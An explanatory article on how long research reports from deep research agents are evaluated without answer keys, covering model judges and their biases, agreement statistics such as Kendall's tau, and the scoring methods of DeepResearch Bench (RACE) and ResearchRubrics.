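# Evaluating generated reports without a reference answer

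## Judging a report when there is no answer key

A deep research system is a language-model agent that takes a question, searches the web and other collections, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in February 2025. The launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), described an agent that works through hundreds of online sources and, within tens of minutes, writes a report that would take a person many hours. OpenAI's user guide, *Deep research* (2025), suggests it for tasks such as comparing vendors or summarising how an industry handles an area of policy, and advises readers to check the sources before relying on the result.

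*Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides a deep research system into four parts that run in a loop. A planner splits the question into smaller queries, a search component fetches and filters material, a memory keeps and prunes the intermediate findings, and a writer turns them into text with sources attached. The paper distinguishes this from agentic search, where the agent only has to find a short answer. A program can grade a short answer by comparing it with the correct string. String comparison doesn't work for a report, because evaluators have to judge whether the claims are accurate, whether the citations support them, whether the text is coherent and whether it covers the key points.

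Two good reports could answer the question "How should this city prepare for heat waves?" differently. One might concentrate on cooling centres and a system for phoning elderly people who live alone. The other might focus on tree cover and building codes, because those affect how hot the streets will be in twenty years. Both can be accurate and well sourced. Which one is better depends on the budget and on whether the reader runs the health department or the planning office. Any such report should get certain facts right, such as how many residents died in the last heat wave, but a list of those facts would not answer the question.

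Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepResearch Bench* that it is "almost impossible" to establish a standard answer for complex research queries. Relying entirely on human reviewers is not very practical either, since a thorough review of one report takes, by the paper's estimate, 30 to 60 minutes even for someone with doctoral training, and a developer may want to compare thousands of reports.

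### From word overlap to model judges

Older automatic scores compare an output with a good answer that someone has already written. BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced for machine translation in 2002, counts how many of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in a human translation, and penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE, introduced for summaries in 2004, mostly does the reverse, measuring how much of a human summary's wording appears in the output.

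Counting the words an output shares with a human-written text works tolerably for translation, because two good translations of a sentence tend to share words. In a report, though, contradictory advice can match more words than similar advice. If the human text recommends "open cooling centres in public libraries", then "close cooling centres in public libraries" matches five words out of six, while "let people shelter in air-conditioned reading rooms" matches only "in". The heat-wave question also has no single human text to compare against.

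Asking another language model to judge became the dominant alternative. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-turn questions across eight categories, including writing, maths and coding, and collected answers from six chat models. They then asked GPT-4, and separately 58 people, most of them graduate students, which of two answers was better. GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, about as often as the people agreed with one another (81%). This result became the standard justification for using a model as judge, and many later benchmarks rely on it.

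The figure leaves out every comparison in which either judge declared a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. This cut the first-turn sample from 1,343 votes to 859. With those cases included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with one another 63% of the time, while random choice among three outcomes would give 33%. Agreement also depended heavily on which models were compared, ranging from about 70% when two models were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was far better. The answers were chat responses averaging under 200 tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of an English word), whereas a research report often runs to many thousands.

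A machine judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Suppose each person independently sides with the majority nine times in ten. Two people then agree on 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²), while a judge that always gave the majority's verdict would agree with each of them on 90%. Inter-annotator agreement, the rate at which human raters agree with one another, is therefore a useful benchmark for a judge but not an upper limit, and exceeding it does not by itself show that a judge has better judgment than a careful expert.

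### What goes into a judge and what comes out

A judge, in this literature, is a language model with a prompt that asks it to score or compare outputs. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, write it as a function. Slightly simplified:

*verdict* = *J*(*question*, *instructions*, *report*₁, …, *report*ₖ)

The instructions specify the kind of verdict the judge should return. They may also include a rubric (a list of criteria, often weighted, to check one by one) or other material to judge against. Most judges also explain their verdict.

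In pointwise judging, the judge evaluates one report and usually gives it a score. In pairwise judging, the judge compares two reports and either chooses one or declares a tie. In listwise judging, the judge compares three or more reports and either ranks them or gives each a score.

Pointwise judging needs only one model call per report, but the scores bunch together. In preliminary experiments, Du and colleagues found that models shown one report at a time tended to give uniformly high marks, which hid real differences. Zheng and colleagues add that absolute scores are likely to change more than pairwise choices if a different model does the judging.

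Pairwise judging gives the model another report to compare against, but ten reports make 45 pairs, or 90 calls if each pair is judged in both orders. A sorting algorithm would normally need far fewer comparisons, but it can't be trusted here because judges are not always transitive. A model may choose A over B and B over C, and then C over A. Evaluators therefore often collect many pairwise choices and fit one rating per system to them, commonly with the Bradley-Terry model. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) surveys these trade-offs and also notes that surface traits such as tone and wordiness have more influence on pairwise comparisons, by human judges as well as models, while pointwise scores are easier to manipulate with text written for that purpose. Listwise judging supplies the most context per call, but judging research reports this way requires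 fitting several very long documents into one prompt.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a score of 5 against a score of 4 often doesn't predict a win in a direct comparison. A result from one form of judging is therefore weak evidence about how a judge performs in another.

Three biases recur. A judge with position bias tends to choose by the order in which the reports appear. On pairs of very similar answers, Zheng and colleagues got the same verdict from GPT-4 in both orders only 65% of the time. A judge with length bias tends to score longer text higher even when it is no better. When Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of each answer's own list, two of their three judges each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two. A judge with self-preference tends to favour text from its own model or model family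 more than the text's quality explains. This bias is harder to establish, and the 2023 data were too limited to show whether it was present.

### Two meanings of "reference"

Among the optional material in a judge's instructions there is often something called a reference, and the word covers two quite different things.

In the older sense, a reference is an answer key, which is a text or list of facts that the evaluators accept as correct. Li and colleagues use this sense when they describe reference-based evaluation as comparison with an established standard. Zheng and colleagues found that a key greatly helped GPT-4 grade maths answers. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 trials. When they first had it solve the problem on its own and put that solution into the grading prompt, the failures fell to 3 in 20. This method works because a judge can find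 the solution to a maths problem. If a judge first wrote its own heat-wave plan, that plan would only be a third opinion, not a key to grade the others against.

The other kind of reference is an anchor report, which is another generated report that the judge sees for comparison. Du and colleagues call their scoring method "reference-based", and their references are reports that Google's Gemini deep research product wrote in April 2025. They chose good reports, but nobody certified them as correct. Using an anchor to spread out the scores is sensible, but a high mark then means "better than the anchor", and if both reports repeat the same mistake, the comparison doesn't help the judge catch it. From here on, "reference answer" means an answer key and "anchor report" means a generated report used for comparison, whatever the original papers call them.

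### Four proxies for quality

Without an answer key, evaluators measure a proxy, which is something they can count in place of the quality they care about. They mostly rely on four proxies.

Rubric compliance is the share of a rubric's criteria that a report meets, usually weighted. A judge score is a model's numerical rating of a report's quality, either overall or on one dimension such as depth. A preference rate is the share of comparisons in which people or a judge choose one report or system over another. It is hard to interpret unless the evaluators say how they handled ties.

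*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures of citation support. Citation precision is the proportion of citations that support the claims they are attached to, and citation recall is the proportion of claims that their citations fully support. If a report makes ten claims, and four each have one citation that fully supports them while the other six have none, its precision is 100% and its recall is 40%.

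Each of these four measures could rise without the report getting better. One sentence about cooling centres may satisfy the criterion "discusses cooling centres", and a report can cite every claim perfectly by making only a few cautious ones. The measures are also less independent than they look. A language model usually does the rubric and citation checking as well, so a weakness in the judge can affect all four.

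### Measuring agreement with people

Meta-evaluation tests an evaluation method rather than a report. It usually involves having people and the judge rate the same reports and checking how closely their ratings match. There are several ways to compute the match, and they can give very different impressions of the same judge.

In an invented example, two systems, North and South, each write two reports on the heat-wave question. People and a judge score all four reports out of ten.

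| Report | Human score | Judge score |
|---|---|---|
| North 1 | 9 | 7 |
| North 2 | 4 | 8 |
| South 1 | 6 | 6 |
| South 2 | 5 | 5 |

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs that the judge and the people put in the same order. Four reports make six pairs. The judge and the people both ranked North 1 above each of the South reports, and South 1 above South 2, so they agree on three pairs. They disagree on the other three, which all involve North 2, because the people ranked it last and the judge ranked it first. Pairwise agreement is therefore 3/6, or 50%, which is what tossing a coin for each pair would give on average.

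Kendall's tau expresses the same count on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed order) to 1 (identical order). With *C* pairs in the same order and *D* in opposite order,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*) = (3 − 3) / 6 = 0.

*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) shows that when there are no ties, tau equals twice the pairwise agreement minus one. A tau of 0.4 in one paper and an agreement of 70% in another are therefore the same result, provided neither has ties.

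Neither measure accounts for the size of a disagreement, which *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) criticizes in tau. In the example, the people scored North 2 five points below North 1 but only one point below South 2. The judge reversed both pairs, and the two reversals count equally, although the one-point difference might be little more than noise in the human scores.

Ties cause more trouble. The common correction, tau-b, keeps *C* − *D* on top and divides by

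√((*C* + *D* + *H*)(*C* + *D* + *J*)),

where *H* counts the pairs that only the humans tie and *J* the pairs that only the judge ties. A pair that both sides tie appears nowhere in the formula. Change the example so that the people and the judge each give both South reports 5.5. They still agree about that pair, so pairwise agreement, if it counts matching ties, stays at 50%. But *C* has dropped to 2, and tau-b falls from 0 to −0.2. *Ties Matter* (2023) gives a starker case, in which existing versions of tau rate a metric that misorders one pair in 15 about level with, or below, a metric that misorders six. Researchers in machine translation, where these measures have a long record, have changed their rule for ties more than once, according to *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023). An agreement figure without its tie rule is incomplete.

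The comparison so far has been at the instance level, report by report. Evaluators often want to rank systems instead, so they average each system's scores before comparing. In the original table, the people give North an average of 6.5 and South 5.5, while the judge gives North 7.5 and South 5.5. Both rank North first, so system-level agreement is perfect, with a tau of 1 over the two systems, even though the same judge did no better than chance on individual reports and would have chosen the worst of the four for the city.

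Averaging lets errors on single reports cancel, which is a real improvement if the errors are random. It would not remove a consistent preference for one system's style. There are also very few systems to rank, so a ranking can easily be right by chance, as a random guess would be half the time with two systems.

The gap also appears in real benchmarks, which have more systems and many more questions. When Du and colleagues had a judge score reports from four systems with a plain prompt, the systems' average scores correlated with the human averages at 0.99, but pairwise agreement on individual reports was 59%. The correlation is the relevant figure for someone deciding which product to buy, though it rests on four data points. Someone using the judge to pick the better of two drafts, or to reward single reports during training, needs the pairwise agreement.

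## DeepResearch Bench and criteria generated for each task

Du and colleagues developed RACE (Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation), a form of task-aware judging in which a model reads the question and writes criteria for it before scoring any report. RACE agreed with people on 71% of report pairs, compared with 59% for the plain prompt used as a baseline on the same reports.

Du and colleagues released the benchmark in June 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. It has 100 tasks across 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. To set the mix of fields, they took 96,147 queries that people had typed into a chatbot with web search and used a model to select the 44,019 that called for repeated searching and a written report. People with doctorates or more than five years' experience in a field then wrote new tasks, divided among the fields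 in roughly the same proportions as the selected queries.

### How RACE computes a score

RACE begins by having a language model strip the citations out of the report, because long or complicated citation formats can distort the judge's scores. The judge therefore sees only prose, and a fabricated source costs a report nothing at this stage. (FACT, a separate check in the same benchmark, deals with citations.)

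RACE scores every report on the same four dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. Du and colleagues fixed these in advance because criteria that a model writes from scratch can drift from the aims of the evaluation. For each task, the model divides a total weight of 1 among the four dimensions, and RACE averages the weights over several trials. The prompt includes an example about investing in suburban charging stations for electric cars, where insight gets 0.35, comprehensiveness 0.30, instruction following 0.20 and readability 0.15.

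Next, the judge writes criteria for each dimension and gives each criterion an explanation and a weight. The weights within a dimension also add up to 1. Another example in the prompts is about how remote work affects commercial property in large American cities. Its comprehensiveness criteria include coverage of offices, shops and industrial space (0.20) and differences between cities (0.15). For the heat-wave question, the criteria might include whether the report identifies the residents most at risk and whether it compares the costs of different measures.

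Only then does the judge see any reports. It receives the target, which is the report under evaluation, together with an anchor report on the same task. It compares the two on every criterion and gives each a score from 0 to 10. RACE uses the weights to combine these scores into one total per report. If *T* is the target's total and *A* is the anchor's,

final score = 100 × *T* / (*T* + *A*).

Suppose the judge applies the charging-station weights and gives these invented scores:

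| Dimension | Weight | Target | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| Insight | 0.35 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Instruction following | 0.20 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Weighted total | | 8.0 | 8.4 |

The final score is 100 × 8.0 / 16.4, or 48.8. A score of 50 means parity with the anchor.

The formula compresses differences between reports. If the anchor stays at 8.4, targets with totals of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 get final scores of 41.7, 45.5, 48.8, 51.7 and 54.3. A mediocre report and a perfect one are less than 13 points apart, and each extra point from the judge adds less than the one before. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the top scores are close together and advise readers to look at rankings and proportional differences. They liken scores of 45 and 50 to human scores of 90 and 100. This overstates how well the weaker report did, because a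 final score of 45 means that the judge gave it 45/55, or 82%, of the anchor's total.

The anchor's total also changes from one comparison to the next. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who ran both RACE and their own evaluator in *CompareDR*, note that the judge scores the anchor again alongside each new target. An unusually good target can therefore gain twice, once from its own marks and again if the judge marks the anchor down by comparison.

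### The human study and the ablation

To test RACE, Du and colleagues used the 50 Chinese tasks and reports from four systems, which were the deep research products of Gemini, OpenAI and Perplexity, and xAI's Grok Deeper Search. Three experts scored all four reports on each task. More than 70 people with master's degrees and relevant expertise took part, each handling at most three tasks. They spent about an hour and a half on each task, or about 22 minutes per report. That is less than their own estimate for a thorough review, so the scores probably reflect an informed reading rather than a careful check of the contents.

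The 50 tasks give 300 pairs of reports. In each pair, the report with the higher average of the three experts' overall scores counted as better. The study also included an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes parts of a method to see how much each contributes.

| Method | Pairwise agreement with experts (%) | Correlation of system averages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full RACE | 71.33 | 99.54 |
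| No weights | 71.11 | 99.69 |
| No dimension weights | 70.89 | 99.54 |
| No criterion weights | 70.67 | 99.62 |
| Target and anchor swapped | 69.56 | 97.20 |
| Static criteria | 68.33 | 98.73 |
| No anchor | 66.56 | 97.46 |
| Plain prompt | 58.89 | 98.89 |
| Agreement between experts | 68.44 | |

Removing the anchor lowered agreement the most, by almost five percentage points, or about 14 of the 300 pairs. Removing both sets of weights lowered it by only 0.22 points, which is less than one pair. This drop was smaller than the drop from removing either set alone, which suggests that these small differences are noise.

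A likely reason is that reports that do well on one dimension tend to do well on the others. In the June 2025 results, the four systems rank in the same order on comprehensiveness, insight and readability. On instruction following, only the top two swap places, and they are 0.09 points apart. When scores are correlated like this, most sensible weightings produce the same ranking. In the invented example above, equal weights would change the final score only from 48.8 to 49.2.

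The criteria generated for each task account for a modest part of the gain. When every task used the same static list of criteria, agreement was three points lower than with full RACE, a difference of about nine pairs. But agreement with the static list and an anchor was still more than nine points higher than with the plain prompt. Most of the improvement seems to come from giving the judge some list of criteria and another report to compare against.

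Full RACE also agreed with the experts more often than they agreed with one another, but it only had to match the average of three experts, and the gap is about nine of the 300 pairs. An agreement rate near 70% would have a standard error of about 2.6 points if the pairs were independent, but they are not, since each report appears in three of them.

The 99.54% correlation is even weaker evidence, since it rests on four system averages. The plain prompt reaches 98.89%, and RACE without an anchor scores lower than that despite getting about 23 more pairs right. A high correlation is easy to reach because the systems fall into two groups. On the full benchmark, Gemini scored 48.88 and OpenAI 46.98, while Perplexity scored 42.25 and Grok 40.24. A judge that reversed the order within both groups would still produce averages that correlate with these at about 0.84.

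Du and colleagues also calculated correlations within each task, which are more informative about individual reports. They first dropped the 13 tasks on which the experts were least consistent, those with an intraclass correlation below zero. This correlation is negative when the experts' disagreements about each report outweigh the differences between reports. On the remaining 37 tasks, the judge's scores had an average correlation with the experts' of 0.60 under RACE and 0.40 under the plain prompt.

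Leaving out the 13 tasks is defensible, since the human scores for them were not consistent enough for a judge to match. But they make up a quarter of the sample, and users cannot tell in advance which new tasks will be like them. The pairwise figures, which use all 50 tasks, better show how RACE performs on an arbitrary question. Neither measure covers the English half of the benchmark, because all the human scores are for Chinese tasks.

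### Gemini as judge, anchor and winner

In the original benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria and scored the reports. The anchors came from Google's deep research product, which ran on the same model and ranked first. The result could therefore be circular, because a Gemini judge may have rewarded reports for resembling what Gemini writes.

The choice of anchor does explain Gemini's score of 48.88, because a product compared with its own recent reports should score close to 50. But this doesn't guarantee first place, because another system can score above 50. The results that accompany the conference version still used Gemini as the judge and its reports as anchors, yet Du and colleagues list Gemini at 49.71 and an open-source agent from the software company LangChain, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, at 50.60.

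The direct reply available in the original paper is a comparison of four judge models. Using full RACE, Du and colleagues measured how often each one agreed with the experts:

| Judge | Developer | Pairwise agreement (%) | Average cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Google | 71.33 | $0.13 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 70.89 | $0.04 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 70.78 | $0.47 |
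| o3 | OpenAI | 68.11 | $0.37 |

The numbers of pairs on which three of the four judges agree with the experts differ by at most two, so RACE does not need a Gemini judge to match the experts. This does not rule out favouritism towards Gemini, because the comparison gives each judge's overall agreement, not the scores it gave to Gemini's reports. A judge could favour Gemini in close cases, judge other pairs slightly better, and finish with the same percentage. All four judges also used the same Gemini anchors.

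The correlation between system averages is more useful for comparing systems than for judging individual reports. If the experts had scored OpenAI at least as high as Gemini, the correlation could not have exceeded about 0.98, assuming the judge's averages on the Chinese tasks resembled those on the full benchmark. The reported value is 0.995, which suggests that the experts also ranked Gemini first.

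Stronger evidence came after Du and colleagues replaced the judge for a reason unrelated to the objection. Google had announced that it would retire Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2026, and on 11 May they made OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the official judge. The Meituan LongCat Team, which develops a competing system, reproduces the leaderboard of 14 September in its *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026). The original four systems are in the same order as before: Gemini (49.98), OpenAI (47.84), Perplexity (43.05) and Grok (41.22). Since an OpenAI judge also scored Google's product above OpenAI's, bias in the Gemini judge is not a good explanation for the original ranking.

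The anchors are still the April 2025 Gemini reports, so the part of the objection about them is unresolved. A judge may treat an anchor's length or structure as the norm and mark down reports that differ. Scoring the same systems against anchors from a different product would test this.

Developers who reuse RACE can also recreate the problem. *AgentDisCo* (2026), which presents a research agent of that name, introduces a separate set of questions and uses the agent's own reports as the ones that others are scored against, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. On those questions, a score of 50 means that a system matched AgentDisCo.

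### The present judge and leaderboard

Before changing the judge, Du and colleagues tested three candidates on the 200 reports that the experts had scored. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on 73.00% of pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 71.33% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 71.00%. In the announcement, agreement between the experts is 68.78%, slightly above the paper's figure, and the candidates' margins over it are 1.3 to 3 points. Those margins subtract the experts' pairwise agreement from a composite score, which is the average of each candidate's pairwise agreement and three correlations. On pairwise agreement alone, the margins are 2.2 to 4.2 points.

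The composite is also misleading because it is lower for GPT-5.5 than for the original Gemini judge, 71.82 against 72.56, even though GPT-5.5 did better on pairwise agreement and both within-task correlations. The whole drop comes from the correlation of the four system averages, which makes up a quarter of the composite and was 89.70% for GPT-5.5 against 99.54% for Gemini.

The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* lists the top three entries on the official leaderboard on 14 September 2026 as ATH-Voicepica-DeepResearch at 55.99, cellcog-max at 55.78 and SPIA DeepResearch at 55.12. Scores from before the change of judge are on a different scale and are not comparable with these. In April 2026, for instance, Du and colleagues listed Grep.ai in second place with 56.09 under the Gemini judge.

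A score of 55.99 means that the judge gave the leading system about 1.27 times as many points as the anchor. Scores may not be able to go much higher, since a target with a perfect 10 gets only 57.1 if the anchor's total on the task is 7.5. The anchors were among the best reports available in April 2025, but the leading systems have since passed them, and the formula compresses those systems' scores into a narrow range. In the LongCat team's tests, its own system scored 55.25 and ChatGPT's deep research product scored 54.95. The 0.30 gap is roughly a tenth of a point on the judge's ten-point scale, and the team says its figures do not establish statistical significance.

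Wu and colleagues tested whether RACE can detect modest changes in a single report. They had a language model revise each of 40 reports in three ways, to make it better, worse, or different but equally good. The edits mostly changed the analysis, qualifications and presentation while keeping the facts and range of topics. Human reviewers confirmed which way the quality had changed. RACE, with GPT-5.5 as judge and a Gemini anchor, then scored the originals and the revisions.

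RACE recognised 12 of 40 improvements, 20 of 40 degradations and 17 of 39 neutral revisions, for a total of 49 of 119, or 41%. Calling every revision an improvement would have been right 34% of the time. RACE's accuracy was this low even though Wu and colleagues chose the threshold for calling a tie, about 0.3 points, to suit its scores on these same revisions. Their own evaluator, which compares reports directly with one another, got 77 of 119 right with a threshold chosen the same way. The size of the gap is uncertain because they designed both the test and the winning evaluator, and the two methods used different judge models.

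RACE's design helps explain its low result. The judge scores a report and its revision against the anchor in separate calls, so the difference between the two final scores contains the noise from both calls. Averaging over 100 tasks removes much of that noise from a ranking of systems, but a comparison of two drafts uses only one task.

### Criteria written from the question alone

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, measured the effect of including criteria for a particular kind of task in a judge's prompt. They used 1,753 items from RewardBench 2, a test for judges in which each item has a question and four short answers, one of them known to be the best. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, and an item counted as correct only if the best answer scored higher than the other three.

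The standard prompt lists general qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The modified prompt adds one sentence for each of the five categories of question. The sentence for maths told the judge to focus on whether the reasoning was valid, the steps correct and the final answer accurate. The wording was fixed before any results were collected, so it could not be tuned to the test.

With GPT-5.4 as the judge, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.7%, at almost no extra cost. Most of the gain came from maths (up 12 points) and safety (up 3.3). Accuracy on following precise instructions fell from 34.0% to 32.1%, but this change and those in factuality and relevance to the question were within the margin of error. Ties for the top score fell from 20.4% of items to 17.4%. Since every tie counted as an error, part of the gain may simply be due to the judge giving equal scores less often.

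Averaging eight scores for each answer helped far more, raising accuracy to 81.5% at five times the cost. Adding the task-specific sentence as well raised it to 83.6%. Lail and Markham also tried showing the judge an answer to another question with its score, to help it use the scale consistently. This raised accuracy by one or two points with a single score but made almost no difference when they averaged eight. An anchor report in RACE does more than such an example can, because it answers the same question and shows the judge what another report covered. Some of the anchor's benefit might still come from reducing noise, and the RACE ablation did not test whether averaging repeated scores would make up for removing the anchor.

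These were short answers with a known best choice, and people wrote the added sentences for whole categories. In RACE, a model writes a longer list of criteria for each question, from the question alone. It can infer that a heat-wave plan should discuss vulnerable residents, but it may lack the information that most of the deaths in this city's last heat wave occurred in two districts, and would then have no basis for a criterion about those districts.

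*Judge Like Human Examiners* (Yu, Zhou et al., 2026) compared checklists written from the question alone with weighted scoring points taken from a reference answer. The ten kinds of task tested all required a model to read supplied material and write a long answer. On financial questions, the checklist scores had a rank correlation of 0.12 with GPT-4o's ranking of answer quality, against 0.55 for the scoring points. On meeting summaries, the figures were 0.30 and 0.58. These results are mainly evidence of agreement with another model. The scoring points also need a reference answer, which an open research question doesn't have.

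Expert-written reports offer a partial substitute. For *DeepResearch Bench II* (2026), Du and several of the same co-authors drew 9,430 criteria from such reports to cover 132 tasks, or about 71 criteria per task. *DeepResearch Bench II* argues that when language models define the criteria directly, scores can be biased relative to experts' judgments and hard to verify. Du and colleagues still maintain the original benchmark.

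## ResearchRubrics and criteria written by people

Evaluators can ask people to write the criteria for a good report instead of having a model infer them. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for 101 research questions in *ResearchRubrics*. They collected 2,593 criteria, between 20 and 43 per question, and no language model drafted or suggested any of them. Scale AI, which produces training data and evaluations for AI developers, released the benchmark in November 2025, and ICLR published the paper in 2026.

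Sharma and colleagues think criteria like RACE's may be circular, because models write both the criteria and the anchor reports. They also doubt that human review fixes this, since people who start from a model's list may stick too closely to it and miss what it left out.

The work took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per question. One person wrote a question and its criteria, a second commented on the drafts until they were good enough to approve, and a third independently reviewed the result and made final changes. In the paper's illustration, the first person asks whether social media is good or bad and drafts the criterion "Did it talk about different stuff like politics?", with a weight of 1. The final version requires the report to identify at least five areas of society, such as mental health and the economy, and has a weight of 5.

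Sharma and colleagues call these contributors experts, meaning people with a strong background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics who were skilled at designing and evaluating tasks. The contributors worked only in fields they knew, but they were not specialists in the subject of each question. Their lack of specialist knowledge probably matters little for a question about finding a flat within a budget, but more for one about the causes of a historical conflict. The benchmark includes both types, with consumer research making up about 11% of its questions and historical analysis 13%. The largest group, at 17%, is about AI and machine learning.

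### Six kinds of criterion

| Kind | Share of criteria (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit requirements | 39.4 | Asked to explain a medical treatment, the report also mentions side effects or costs |
| Explicit requirements | 27.7 | Asked to compare two options and recommend one, it compares them on relevant traits and makes a clear choice |
| Synthesis of information | 15.8 | Asked to summarise several studies of renewable energy, it identifies trends across them |
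| Communication quality | 7.8 | Asked for a blog post for a general audience, it is well organised and avoids jargon |
| Instruction following | 5.8 | Told to leave out a topic, it leaves the topic out |
| Use of references | 3.5 | Asked for recent findings on language models, it cites key papers and links its claims to them |

The largest group, implicit requirements, also depends most on what the writers know, because the question doesn't mention these points.

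Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. A response that fails a criterion weighted 4 or 5 is "fundamentally flawed or incorrect". A weight of 2 or 3 marks an important feature of a strong response, and 1 marks a welcome detail. Negative criteria describe faults, from a minor tangent (−1) to an error that makes the response harmful or invalidates its reasoning (−4 or −5). Sharma and colleagues call criteria weighted ±4 or ±5 mandatory and the rest optional.

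The writers seem to have applied this scale loosely. One criterion in the social media example gives −4 for uncited blanket statements about mental health, which are a real fault but hardly make a report harmful or invalidate all its reasoning.

### From verdicts to a score

A judge receives the whole report with one criterion at a time and returns one of three verdicts: satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Scoring the three systems in the study therefore takes 7,779 verdicts. If *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *mᵢ* is 1, 0.5 or 0 according to the verdict, the report's score is

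*S* = Σ *wᵢmᵢ* / Σ max(*wᵢ*, 0).

The denominator is the sum of the positive weights only, so a report scores 100% if it satisfies every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults. A negative criterion is "satisfied" when the report has the fault, so a report can score below zero if its penalties outweigh the credit it earns.

Sharma and colleagues also use binary grading, which counts "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". Their social media example has three criteria:

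| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Ternary points | Binary points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies at least five areas of society | +5 | Satisfied | 5 | 5 |
| Mentions a policy or regulatory response | +3 | Not satisfied | 0 | 0 |
| Makes blanket statements without citations | −4 | Partially satisfied | −2 | 0 |
| Total | | | 3 | 5 |
| Total divided by 8 | | | 37.5% | 62.5% |

Binary grading is the more lenient method here, although Sharma and colleagues describe it as a measure of strict compliance. Removing half-marks lowers a report's score on positive criteria and raises it on negative ones.

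The weights can also change the result a great deal when there are so few criteria. The first draft of this rubric used weights of +1, +3 and −5, which, with the same ternary verdicts, give a total of −1.5 out of 4, or −37.5%. A real rubric in the benchmark has about 26 criteria, so changing one weight matters much less.

For the same reason, a report can fail a mandatory criterion and still score highly. Suppose a rubric's positive weights add up to 80. A report that fails one mandatory criterion of weight 5 and satisfies all the others scores 93.75%, even though the scale defines such a report as fundamentally flawed. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 60% could reflect either dangerous gaps or a lack of polish. A separate count of failed mandatory criteria would distinguish the two cases.

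### Scores of three systems in late 2025

Sharma and colleagues tested the deep research products of Google, OpenAI and Perplexity as they stood in late 2025.

| System | Ternary score (%) | Binary score (%) | Average length (words) | Correlation of length with ternary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67.7 | 61.5 | 7,519 | 0.28 |
| OpenAI | 66.4 | 59.7 | 6,270 | 0.27 |
| Perplexity | 56.6 | 48.7 | 1,829 | 0.15 |

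Implicit requirements accounted for 45% to 49% of the failed criteria in an average report. They make up 39% of all criteria, so the systems failed them only somewhat more often than they failed criteria overall.

Systems scored somewhat lower on questions that need longer chains of reasoning. Between the shallowest and deepest tasks, average ternary scores fell from 71.9% to 66.1% for Gemini, from 69.1% to 64.9% for OpenAI, and from 59.3% to 55.9% for Perplexity. Sharma and colleagues describe a "universal performance collapse" on tasks with more than four dependent steps, but their averages don't show a drop that large.

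Longer reports tended to score higher, but the correlations within each system are weak. Even a correlation of 0.28 means length accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores, and Perplexity's correlation could easily be due to chance. Sharma and colleagues suggest that longer reports may contain more of what the criteria ask for, or that judges may favour length even when they check one item at a time. Separating these explanations would require reports that differ in length but contain the same information.

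### Binary and ternary grading

Nine annotators graded all 303 reports, and Sharma and colleagues compared their verdicts with those of three judge models. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which works as follows. For each possible verdict, precision is the share of the judge's uses of it that match the human verdict, and recall is the share of the human uses that the judge also gave. F1 combines the two:

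F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one.

Suppose people mark 70 of 100 criteria as satisfied and 30 as not satisfied, and the judge agrees on 60 of the 70 and 18 of the 30. It agrees with people 78% of the time. Its F1 is 0.85 for "satisfied" and 0.62 for "not satisfied", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.73. A judge that marked everything as satisfied would agree 70% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.41.

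*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison on 3,695 verdicts from 12 reports, using labels that people had reviewed. The ranges in the table cover reports from the three systems in ResearchRubrics.

| Benchmark | Judge | Binary macro-F1 | Ternary macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | GPT-5 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.54–0.55 |
| ResearchRubrics | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.53 |
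| ResearchRubrics | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72–0.76 | 0.56–0.57 |
| DRBench Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| DRBench Pro | Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| DRBench Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.87 | 0.63 |

Every judge agreed more closely with people under binary grading. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart, and Huang and colleagues also adopted binary scores. EvalScope, a later evaluation toolkit, reports only the binary score, according to its *ResearchRubrics* documentation.

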